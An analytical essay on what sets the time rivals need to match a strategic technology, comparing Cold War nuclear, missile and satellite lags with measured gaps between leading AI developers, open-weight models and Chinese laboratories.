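# What makes rivals quick or slow to replicate a strategic technology, and how frontier AI compares

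## What is a replication lag, and which features are thought to set its length?

A replication lag is the time between the first working example of a technology and a rival's first comparable one. The rival may be a state that wants a weapon its adversary already has, or a company that wants to sell what a competitor sells. Some lags have lasted a few months and others close to twenty years. Governments spend heavily in the hope of a long lag. In 2014, for example, the United States began its "third offset strategy", a plan to keep its armed forces ahead through new technology. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a US Air Force officer's thesis on how long such leads last, cites basic estimates that the plan would cost at least $18 billion in its first five years. Leads in frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems that exist at a given date, have tended to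 last months rather than years.

Economists had a version of the idea by 1961. In *International trade and technical change*, Posner tried to explain why developed countries with very similar economies trade manufactured goods with each other. He argued that when an industry in one country improves its technique, that country has a cost advantage until the rest of the world reproduces the innovation. This delay is a replication lag, though Posner used a different name for it.

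Measuring a replication lag requires deciding what counts as a match. A first successful test is the easiest event to date, but it may be a poor guide to use. Lehman (2016), in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, describes the first Soviet satellite as "primarily a technology demonstration". A stricter standard is a fielded weapon, one that armed forces hold in numbers and can use. The strictest is equal performance, and even the leader's own technology can take years after its first test to perform well. One contributor to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, roughly estimates that nuclear weapons took about four years to make and another four to overtake conventional explosives substantially, and asks readers to correct the figures. If they are about right, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb at roughly the time that American bombs were substantially overtaking conventional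 explosives.

The table below uses the loosest standard, measuring from the first country's first success to the rival's first success, because those dates are the most certain. A satellite counts only if the country's own rocket carried it. This rule lengthens Britain's lag from under five years to fourteen, because its first satellite flew on an American rocket in April 1962 and Britain did not launch one itself until October 1971.

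| Technology | First example | Rival's first | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite on own rocket | USSR, October 1957 | US, February 1958 | 0.3 |
| Intercontinental missile, full-range flight | USSR, August 1957 | US, November 1958 | 1.3 |
| Hydrogen bomb (two-stage) | US, November 1952 | USSR, November 1955 | 3.1 |
| Fission bomb | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 4.1 |
| Hydrogen bomb (two-stage) | US, November 1952 | UK, November 1957 | 5.0 |
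| Fission bomb | US, July 1945 | UK, October 1952 | 7.2 |
| Satellite on own rocket | USSR, October 1957 | France, November 1965 | 8.1 |
| Fission bomb | US, July 1945 | France, February 1960 | 14.6 |
| Hydrogen bomb (two-stage) | US, November 1952 | China, June 1967 | 14.6 |
| Hydrogen bomb (two-stage) | US, November 1952 | France, August 1968 | 15.8 |
| Fission bomb | US, July 1945 | China, October 1964 | 19.3 |

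The fission bomb has both a short lag, of four years, and a long one, of nineteen. That difference is larger than the one between the superpowers' lags for the fission bomb and the satellite. The length of a lag also depends on how the device is defined. In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion but lacked the two-stage design. Counting it as a hydrogen bomb cuts the Soviet lag from three years to nine months.

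A lag also differs from the length of an advantage, because a rival can cancel a lead without copying the technology, or have the technology and still be behind. Brow dates the start of the American lead in stealth aircraft, which radar has trouble detecting, to the mid-1980s. He considers ending it in March 1999, when Serbian forces shot down an F-117, but settles on 2002, by which time China and Russia were developing layered defences to keep American forces at a distance. Both end dates are judgements, and the second seems to rest partly on when a Washington think-tank published its first papers on those defences. In neither case did a rival have to build a stealth aircraft. German inventors had the first practical radar in 1904, but Britain held the advantage in 1940 because it had joined its radar stations to fighters and a system of command.

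### Six features of the technology

Explanations of why some technologies are slower to match than others tend to come back to six features:

- A material bottleneck is a scarce substance, component or machine without which nobody can build the technology. It should lengthen the lag, since a rival has to find or make the scarce thing first, as the Soviet Union had to with uranium.
- Tacit knowledge is know-how that people and teams hold and that nobody has fully written down, perhaps because nobody can. It should lengthen the lag, because a rival with all the documents still has to learn by practice.
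- Complexity is the number of interdependent parts that have to work together in the finished product. It should lengthen the lag, because mastering each part does not amount to making them work as a whole.
- Public science is the portion of the underlying research that anyone can read. It should shorten the lag, because rivals begin from the same findings as the leader.
- Commercial sale means that the owner offers the technology on the market and does not keep it as a state secret. It should shorten the lag by putting products, suppliers and trained staff within a rival's reach.
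- A copyable product is one that a rival can duplicate, or take apart and learn from, once a specimen is in hand. It should shorten the lag, because the rival can skip some of the research.

These directions are expectations, and at least one could plausibly be the reverse, because a country that can buy a product may never bother to make it. More than eighty countries have operated satellites, but only fourteen have been able to launch one into orbit themselves.

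The list also leaves out most of what scholars of military power study. Brow compares early-warning radar, the atomic bomb and stealth on four variables: political context, scientific and industrial capacity, security, and the integration of the technology into a strategy. He draws on the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who argues that the money and organisational change an innovation requires determine who adopts it. Money and organisation are connected to the six features, since a material bottleneck is usually expensive and a complex product needs an organisation able to assemble it. But political context and security mainly describe the states involved. Any actual lag depends on both the technology and the rival, which is the first problem with the evidence.

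### Why the record is weak evidence

The table has eleven rows but very few independent cases. The rows cover five countries and four technologies, and the technologies fall into two families. The rocket that made the first intercontinental flight in August 1957 carried Sputnik six weeks later, and a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off. A country that is late with one technology in a family is therefore likely to be late with the other. Six features, each either present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, far more than the number of cases. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, also warns that developing a world-changing technology is partly random, so a second attempt might not give the same result.

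The features also occur together. The fission bomb needed a scarce material and a vast organisation, and its first owner kept it secret and did not sell it. If rivals were slow, any of these could be the reason, and the dates alone cannot show which. Brow's comparison has the same problem with political settings. His radar case comes from a Europe of several competing powers, his bomb case from the two-sided Cold War, and his stealth case largely from the years when the United States had no equal. He concludes that an unstable political setting and integration into a strategy are the two conditions that most favour an advantage. But he studies only one technology in each setting, so the long stealth lead might owe as much to stealth itself as to the collapse of the Soviet Union. His own answer to how long advantages last is "it depends", which he calls wholly unsatisfying.

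The table also leaves out rivals that failed or never tried. All five major powers of the Second World War attempted the atomic bomb, which is why Ord regards it as something of a natural experiment. Germany and Japan had both started by 1941, but neither finished, so neither has a row. States that declined to try because of the likely cost have no row either, and a technology that nobody has matched has no completed lag to record. An average over the remaining rivals, which had both the will and the means, will make a hard technology look easier to match than it was.

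This selection also distorts judgements about causes. Brow ranks scientific and industrial capacity low among his variables because states must be assumed to have it before they can compete. That ranking is reasonable advice for a general choosing where to invest against an equal. But it shows almost nothing about causes, because a condition shared by every case left in the sample cannot explain the differences between them, even if it was necessary.

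A replication lag is measured from the leader's success, regardless of when the rival started or how hard it was working. In Ord's account of the bomb programmes, the Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme from 1939, gave it much lower priority after the German invasion in 1941, and returned to a moderate effort in 1943 with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Its first bomb took ten years counting from 1939 and about six counting from 1943, but its lag behind the United States was four years. Spending also varied widely, even within one country. The American programme spent $15 million in its first three years, under a badly run committee with few resources, and $1.8 billion in the next three.

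Outside help is harder to quantify. According to Brow, Soviet agents inside the American project gave Moscow at least two years' notice that a plutonium bomb was possible. Britain's lag was seven years, but its scientists had worked on the original bomb after Britain merged its programme with the American one in 1943. The Americans, who built the bomb first, also had help. Ord recounts that for two years they did not consider the fast-neutron reaction that a uranium bomb requires, until the British told them about it.

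The British and Chinese hydrogen bombs show that a late start can make a technology look harder to replicate than it was. Britain tested one five years after the United States and China nearly fifteen years after, so China's lag was about three times as long. But China also started later. The British Cabinet agreed to go ahead in July 1954, and Chinese research on the weapon began in 1961. Measured from those dates, Britain took three years and four months and China about six and a half years. China's later start accounts for about two-thirds of the gap of nearly ten years between the two tests.

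Counting from the first fission bomb to the first hydrogen bomb reverses the order. Britain took just over five years, and China took two years and eight months. This comparison somewhat overstates China's speed, because China was already researching the hydrogen bomb three years before it had a fission bomb. China also had the benefit of knowing that three other countries had succeeded. A lag of 14.6 years is therefore poor evidence that the hydrogen bomb was hard to build, though none of this shows that it was easy.

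Commercial history offers more cases. In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, Mansfield (1961) tested a model of imitation against data on twelve innovations in four industries, more technologies than the table above covers. But he measured how quickly firms began using a new technique, which they can often do by buying the equipment. A state shut out of a classified weapons programme cannot do that, so rates of commercial imitation may be a poor guide to how long such a state will take to replicate the technology.

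The other way to learn more from the historical record is to study a single case in detail. Ord breaks the atomic bomb into its separate requirements, such as the idea of a chain reaction, a supply of natural uranium and the separation of its isotopes. He grades the difficulty of each from easy, which almost any major power could manage within a year, to extreme, which took many years of worldwide research or the largest industrial project ever undertaken. He bases the grades on how long a step took, how many programmes failed at it and the particulars of the case. This breakdown reveals more about what delayed a rival than the date of a test can, and most of what is worth learning about the six features probably has to come from such evidence.

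Failure at a step can mislead, though. During the war, American, British and Soviet teams all tried to separate uranium with centrifuges and gave up, so the method would have looked like a dead end in 1945. Small Soviet and American teams later got it working with fairly minor changes, and it proved about fifty times as efficient as the alternatives. Ord attributes the American and Soviet teams' wartime failures to settling too early on one basic design.

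## How far behind the frontier are rival AI developers?

Rivals have mostly trailed the leading AI developers by about two to 14 months, depending on which developers are compared and how the lag is measured. Most of the historical lags in the previous section lasted years.

*Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (Cottier, 2022), an early study of this question, traced how other developers came to have models like GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. Google's DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, but did not announce it for another year. Outside researchers could not obtain a model equal to GPT-3 until Meta released OPT-175B, 23 months after OpenAI described GPT-3. Cottier judged that the cost of computing power had held developers back most, followed by the difficulty of acquiring the right engineering skills. Free software for training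 large models helped them, as did computing time donated by companies and governments.

The two figures differ because Cottier measured gaps between different sets of competitors. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, which are stored in a file. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download that file, while the developer of a closed model keeps it and sells access to the model. Current measurements cover the gaps among the leading American laboratories, between closed and open-weight models, and between American and Chinese developers.

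### Looking back and looking forward

Many of the measurements use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. Epoch AI, the research organisation that calculates the index, estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so it can compare models that have not taken the same tests. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

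In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two ways to measure a gap in months. The backward-looking gap is the time since the frontier was at the rival's current level, which can be calculated from past scores alone. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of the time the rival will need to reach today's frontier.

The backward-looking gap is the time since the frontier was at the rival's current level, and the forward-looking gap is the time the rival will take to reach the frontier's current level. If a rival is D points behind, the frontier has been rising by F points a year and the rival will rise by R points a year, the backward-looking gap is D/F years and the forward-looking gap is D/R years. The two are equal only if F equals R. For example, if the rival is 6 points behind, the frontier has been rising by 18 points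 a year and the rival will rise by 12, the gap is four months looking back and six months looking forward.

Scaling01 applied both to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. The backward-looking estimate put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The forward-looking estimate starts from Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. If the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories stay on trend, they should match it 8.6 and 8.8 months after that launch. The uncertainty is large (6.6 to 12.5 months for one laboratory), and scaling01 had to estimate the ECI scores of both Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview.

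The lags in the previous section's table measure how long rivals took to match what the leader had achieved. Most published AI figures instead measure how long ago the leader was at its rivals' current level, so comparing them with the historical lags can make AI look easier to match than it is.

### The leading American laboratories

The top model usually holds its lead only briefly. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the ECI for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, by Epoch's count, the lead then changed hands 17 times and the median model held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4, at just over three months.

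The count probably exaggerates how often one company overtook another, because it seems to include cases where a company's new model passed its own earlier one. On Epoch's scores, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro passed its GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026. Some of the changes are also too small for the index to measure reliably. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 in March, but Epoch's uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely.

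A company that takes the lead seven weeks after a rival has probably been working on its own model since before the rival's came out, so seven weeks is not the time it takes to copy a model. GPT-4, for example, finished training 218 days before its release, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The short stays in the lead are therefore better evidence of several companies working in parallel at a similar level than of fast copying.

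Some American companies have fallen behind Chinese ones. In July 2026, Nathan Lambert of the AI research newsletter Interconnects ranked the Chinese company Moonshot third among all developers, behind Anthropic and OpenAI but ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. But in September, the model-testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third on its index. The "American lead" is the lead of whichever one or two American companies are in front.

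### Closed and open-weight models

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied widely over that period. It closed completely for a time in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

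Epoch AI put the average gap at four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because four months lies well inside the earlier interval and the new average covers only five months.

The figure also depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It resamples the benchmark scores many times, recalculates the index each time, and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. Requiring the open-weight model to have a higher score outright would raise the average gap from four months to six. Epoch also warns that the true gap may be larger, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading closed laboratories do not always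 release their best models.

Cloutier and colleagues measured something closer to a replication lag. They divided the history of language models into three eras and timed how long an open-weight model took to match the first closed model of each, using benchmarks suited to the era. For the first era, the release dates of GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) and Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) imply a lag of about 16 months. The second era began in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering. An updated version of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched it after 8.5 months. The third era is that of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months.

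Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era. Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and six months is well over half of 8.5. The result also depends on which closed model they count from. Opus 4.5 has almost the same ECI score as GPT-5, which came out three and a half months earlier, so counting from GPT-5 would turn 4.8 months into more than eight. They chose Opus 4.5 because most experts date the era of reliable agents from its release. But they also report that GPT-5.2 did better on their own tests, and that they still prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for daily work although Kimi K3 outscored it.

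The proposed mechanism is more persuasive than the halving. A closed laboratory makes an advance and jumps ahead, other laboratories work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next advance. If this is right, the average lag depends partly on when in the cycle it is measured.

### The United States and China

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so comparisons of Chinese models with the frontier now overlap heavily with comparisons of open-weight models. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025. The average lag is about twice that of open-weight models over nearly the same period. Part of the difference is probably due to Meta, an American company whose Llama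 models kept the open-weight lag short in 2024. Epoch also used a different rule for ties, counting two models as equal in the Chinese comparison only if they were within one ECI point.

Epoch's scores also allow a rough estimate of the lag as measured for the historical cases, from the release of a leading model to the release of the first Chinese model that matched it. Matching GPT-4 took 14 months. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Kimi K2.5 appears to have been the first Chinese model to pass it, nine months later in January 2026. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Kimi K2.6 seems to have passed it eight and a half months later, in April 2026. The margins of error are wide, but eight or nine months is probably a better figure than four to compare with the lags for the satellite and the fission bomb. It is about twice the American lag for the satellite and less than a fifth of the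 Soviet lag for the bomb.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure using a different method. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including two whose questions the developer should not have been able to train on. It concluded that the model performed about as well as GPT-5 and was about eight months behind the frontier. In the results DeepSeek reported, the model appeared to match Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. Some suspicion of CAISI is reasonable because it belongs to one of the two governments in the race, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and published its method, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report.

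Moonshot's results for Kimi K3 warrant the same caution. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, but Scaling01 points out that these included no tests of long documents or cyber security and no serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Two recent estimates of the lag in cyber security, where governments worry most about open-weight models, are close to each other. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a four-month-old closed model on narrow tasks and a seven-month-old one on longer simulated attacks. An earlier group of open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber security at release, but still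 well below the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber security by October 2026. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

GLM-5.2's lag of four to seven months in cyber capability is a poor guide to how long open-weight developers will need to match Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.2 had only matched models from before a large jump in capability. AISI reports that two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began.

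These comparisons generally date a model from its public release, because outsiders have to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models for months while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. Anthropic's staff, for instance, had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. The article would add two months to Epoch's seven. But developers also held models back in the past, as Gopher's hidden year suggests. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that at most 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the public release of Fable 5, about half as long as GPT-4's delay. Release dates may therefore hide part of the lead, but no more of it than they used to.

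### Why 3% and eight months can both be true

Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet commentators still describe China as catching up. Bloomberg Intelligence's comparisons of scores on LiveBench, a ranking of language models, have probably contributed to that impression. The gap averaged 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026 and then fell to 6%, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, Mint reported a gap of 3%, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scoring 81.1 and Anthropic's leading model 83.4.

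This is consistent with a lag of eight months, because a percentage gap in scores doesn't measure time. If many good models score in the low eighties, a difference of two points can separate models released months apart. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, and only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese.

The choice of test matters even more. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%, a relative gap of 6% by Bloomberg's calculation. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, the same models scored 78% and 44%, a relative gap of 44%. Nearly all strong models do well on the science questions, so that test can no longer separate them by much.

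The difference is clearer in CAISI's combined score, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times the odds of solving the same task. The LiveBench scores imply odds only about 17% better for Anthropic's model. The models may well be nearly equal on LiveBench's questions, but those questions cover a small part of what frontier models can do.

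Points on a broader index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), do not convert neatly into months either. In May 2026 Epoch described the open-weight gap of 8 ECI points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, but it estimated the lag at four months. The generous rule for ties accounts for only about two months of that four-and-a-half-month difference. The frontier also moves unevenly, so the same number of points may represent one month of progress or several.

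Epoch also revises the index scores of existing models. In its October 2025 data, o3 scored about 144, some six points behind GPT-5. By May 2026, Epoch had revised o3's score to about 147, which cut the gap by more than half, although neither model had changed.

Sebastian Raschka, a language-model engineer, avoids this problem by using only the first version of an index from Artificial Analysis. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, reports his finding that most major open-weight models were two to six months behind when released. Another tracker, in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses Artificial Analysis's main index and shows a lag that peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and had fallen to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

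The table compares estimates for three Chinese open-weight models around the time of their release. The lowest estimate for each comes from either an Artificial Analysis index or tests the developer chose.

| Model | Yardstick | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection of tests | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | about 8 |
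| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, frozen version (Raschka) | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary score (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 |

Scaling01 attributes much of the difference to how the Artificial Analysis index is weighted, with 58% going to agent tasks and short coding problems. He thinks the index measures everyday usefulness well but general capability poorly. A government worried about cyber attacks could reasonably use a different row of the table from a company choosing a coding assistant.

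### Is the gap widening again?

At the end of November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of tighter American rules on renting out computing power and stronger defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Both reasons are plausible, but the article gives no source or method for the nine-month figure. It contrasts the figure with a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, of three to six months for open-weight models.

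The article's best evidence is the current Artificial Analysis index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the best open-weight models were only 6 points behind the leader. That gap can't be compared with the current 18 points, because Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index in September to give more weight to tests whose contents it keeps private. The rebuilt index may be the better measure, since developers cannot easily train for private tests.

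Raschka's frozen index gives a smaller gap. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December, the latest date in his data, the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had appeared. A backward-looking gap grows by a day every day until the rival's next release, so it will be much larger just before a release than just after it.

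## How long does a scarce material hold a rival up?

The fission bomb is the best historical case for judging how long a scarce material delays a rival. It needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the right kind, and plutonium has to be made in a reactor. In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) call producing fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon.

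The budget of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, supports them. The table shows the project's spending to the end of 1945, from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

| Part of the project | Cost, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials, mostly raw uranium | 103 | 5% |
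| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) estimates that about 80% of the money went to the plants that made fissile material. Nearly three-quarters of the total was spent on "plant", which he takes to mean construction and other one-off costs, so the United States was mostly paying for the capacity to keep making bombs. He argues that Germany failed because it never got near industrial production, even though its scientists were not very far behind.

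Making fissile material had two bottlenecks, the ore and the plants that processed it. A country with no deposits depended on someone willing to sell it ore, even though ore was cheap (all the special materials together came to 5% of the budget). The plants were enormously expensive, but any state with enough money and engineers could in principle build them.

A rival also did not have to spend as much as the United States did. The United States did not know which method would work, so it built two huge uranium plants, for $512 million and $478 million, as well as the plutonium plant at Hanford, which cost about a fifth of the American total. A rival that knew plutonium would work could begin with that alone. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium.

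### Groves's forecast

*How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, compares three forecasts of a Soviet bomb that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave in the autumn of 1945. In September Groves told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industrial problems, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need five to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried and how little it cared about secrecy. In November he told the Senate that a Soviet programme run in complete secrecy would take 15 to 20 years, probably 20.

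Groves publicly justified these figures by citing the poor state of Soviet industry and his low opinion of Soviet engineers. He also had a reason he could not disclose, which was that the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body he chaired, was buying up uranium. The Trust aimed to control the world market in the ore, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014).

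Four days after his Senate testimony, Groves reported on the Trust's progress in a secret letter. Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman of...*, put the Trust countries' share of uranium output at 97%. Gordin describes this as 97% of the world's known uranium, but the letter applies the figure only to output from countries that were already producing. The Trust's hold on lower-grade ore was much weaker:

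- Of the large, lower-grade deposits that could soon be worked commercially, the British Empire had 60%, in South Africa, and Sweden had the other 40%.
- Of the large deposits that might be worked in ten years or more if cost were no object, the Trust countries had 35%. Russia and Argentina shared the rest.

Groves wrote that complete control of the world's uranium was impossible. He thought the Soviet Union probably could not use its own ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". His forecast of a long Soviet delay therefore assumed that Stalin would not be willing to pay whatever it took.

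Groves had not changed his mind by June 1948, 14 months before the Soviet Union tested its bomb. In a magazine article that War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes, he wrote that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent it complete blueprints on the day of victory over Japan. One plant at Oak Ridge had needed 12,000 construction drawings.

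### Why the Soviet Union needed only four years

Groves was right about the obstacles, though none of them was permanent. Gordin concludes that the shortage of uranium, ruined heavy industry and the needs of civilians slowed the Soviet programme more than anything else.

The ore was scarce mainly because few people had looked for it. Before the war, uranium was used mainly as a yellow pigment, and only the post-war search revealed that it was fairly plentiful. The Soviet Union prospected across Central Asia and also used German uranium. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a summary of Gordin's book, puts 40% of the world's known reserves inside the Soviet Union. That is compatible with the Trust's 97% only if one figure measures reserves and the other measures production.

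Stalin also disregarded the cost. He put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population and took industrial equipment from Central and Eastern Europe. In October 1945 Groves had said that five years might be enough for a country that made an all-out effort. That estimate was close, but he wrongly thought such an effort was unlikely.

The effect of espionage is harder to estimate. Gordin says that none of the main American forecasts explicitly allowed for it, so comparing them with the actual date gives a crude estimate. The physicists Hans Bethe, Frederick Seitz and Leo Szilard expected a rival to need until about 1951 to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. If they were right about everything else, espionage saved about two years, but they could easily have been wrong about Soviet industry too.

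The Soviet Union had papers from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos and spied for Moscow. But as Dennis points out in *The Less Apparent Component*, it still had to create an entire nuclear industry, which took four years. The Americans had needed about three and a half, with an undamaged economy and plenty of ore. So the scarcity of uranium and the damage of the war, partly offset by espionage and the knowledge that a bomb was possible, left the Soviet Union only about half a year slower.

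Secret knowledge of the uranium purchases may have made Groves's forecast worse. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a longer delay, and that the shorter predictions were more accurate, though still too long. In October 1946, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets would have a bomb sometime between 1950 and 1953. According to the CIA, this projection did not change much until the Soviet test proved it wrong.

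### A cheaper route

The plants remained an obstacle for longer than the ore did, but they too became easier to replace. The wartime teams had given up on the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine, but it later proved far more efficient than the methods used at Oak Ridge. A country with working centrifuges therefore did not need a plant on the American scale.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or any material that export controls could block. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 had built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives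 a figure of 14, but for countries that had acquired centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources.

In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, Kemp dated the change to the 1970s and 1980s. By then, ordinary manufacturing had overtaken the tools needed to make a centrifuge, which had been state of the art in the 1950s. If he is right, the difficulty of enrichment held back less industrial countries for 25 to 45 years after 1945, far longer than it held back the Soviet Union, which had the resources to use harder methods.

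American officials had reason to expect this. In a once-secret report since published by the National Security Archive, Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant for a few weapons. It estimated that an unindustrialised country such as Cuba could do so within eight years if a larger nation helped.

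Kemp's evidence is strong on whether countries can build centrifuges but weaker on whether they can build bombs, because many of the countries he lists, including Italy and Sweden, never made a weapon. All the countries on his list had also chosen to try building centrifuges, and countries that expect to fail are less likely to start.

Complete weapons projects have not generally become faster. According to *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, every dedicated project that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average, but only three of the ten that began later have succeeded. The count of early projects must exclude wartime Germany and Japan, which both failed. If technical difficulty were the main obstacle, the later projects should have done better.

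Kemp attributes some of the failures to states not knowing how to run a research programme. He thinks political and bureaucratic institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Fissile material alone may not help a state with other problems. Dennis cites news reports that China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and judges that this barely sped up Pakistan's programme. Pakistan still had to learn how to build the weapon, and such know-how is a separate bottleneck.

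### What controls on supply can still do

Kemp concludes that governments cannot rely on restricting technology and should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons. The usual reply is that imperfect controls are still worth having. The Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised the US Congress, had already made this argument in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994). It accepted that controls could not completely block a weapons programme, but defended them because they make a programme harder and more expensive, which buys time for other policies to work.

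Kemp largely agrees. Jenkins reports that he accepts that controls force a state to develop the technology itself and spend time solving problems. They also make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges. According to Nextgov, he also thinks controls can make matters worse for states with weak institutions, such as Libya and Iraq. So he and his critics disagree mainly about how long controls delay a state, and that probably varies a great deal from state to state.

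Controls may explain the failures since 1970, but there are other possible explanations. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force that year, and the states that started late were often poorer and less well organised than those that started early.

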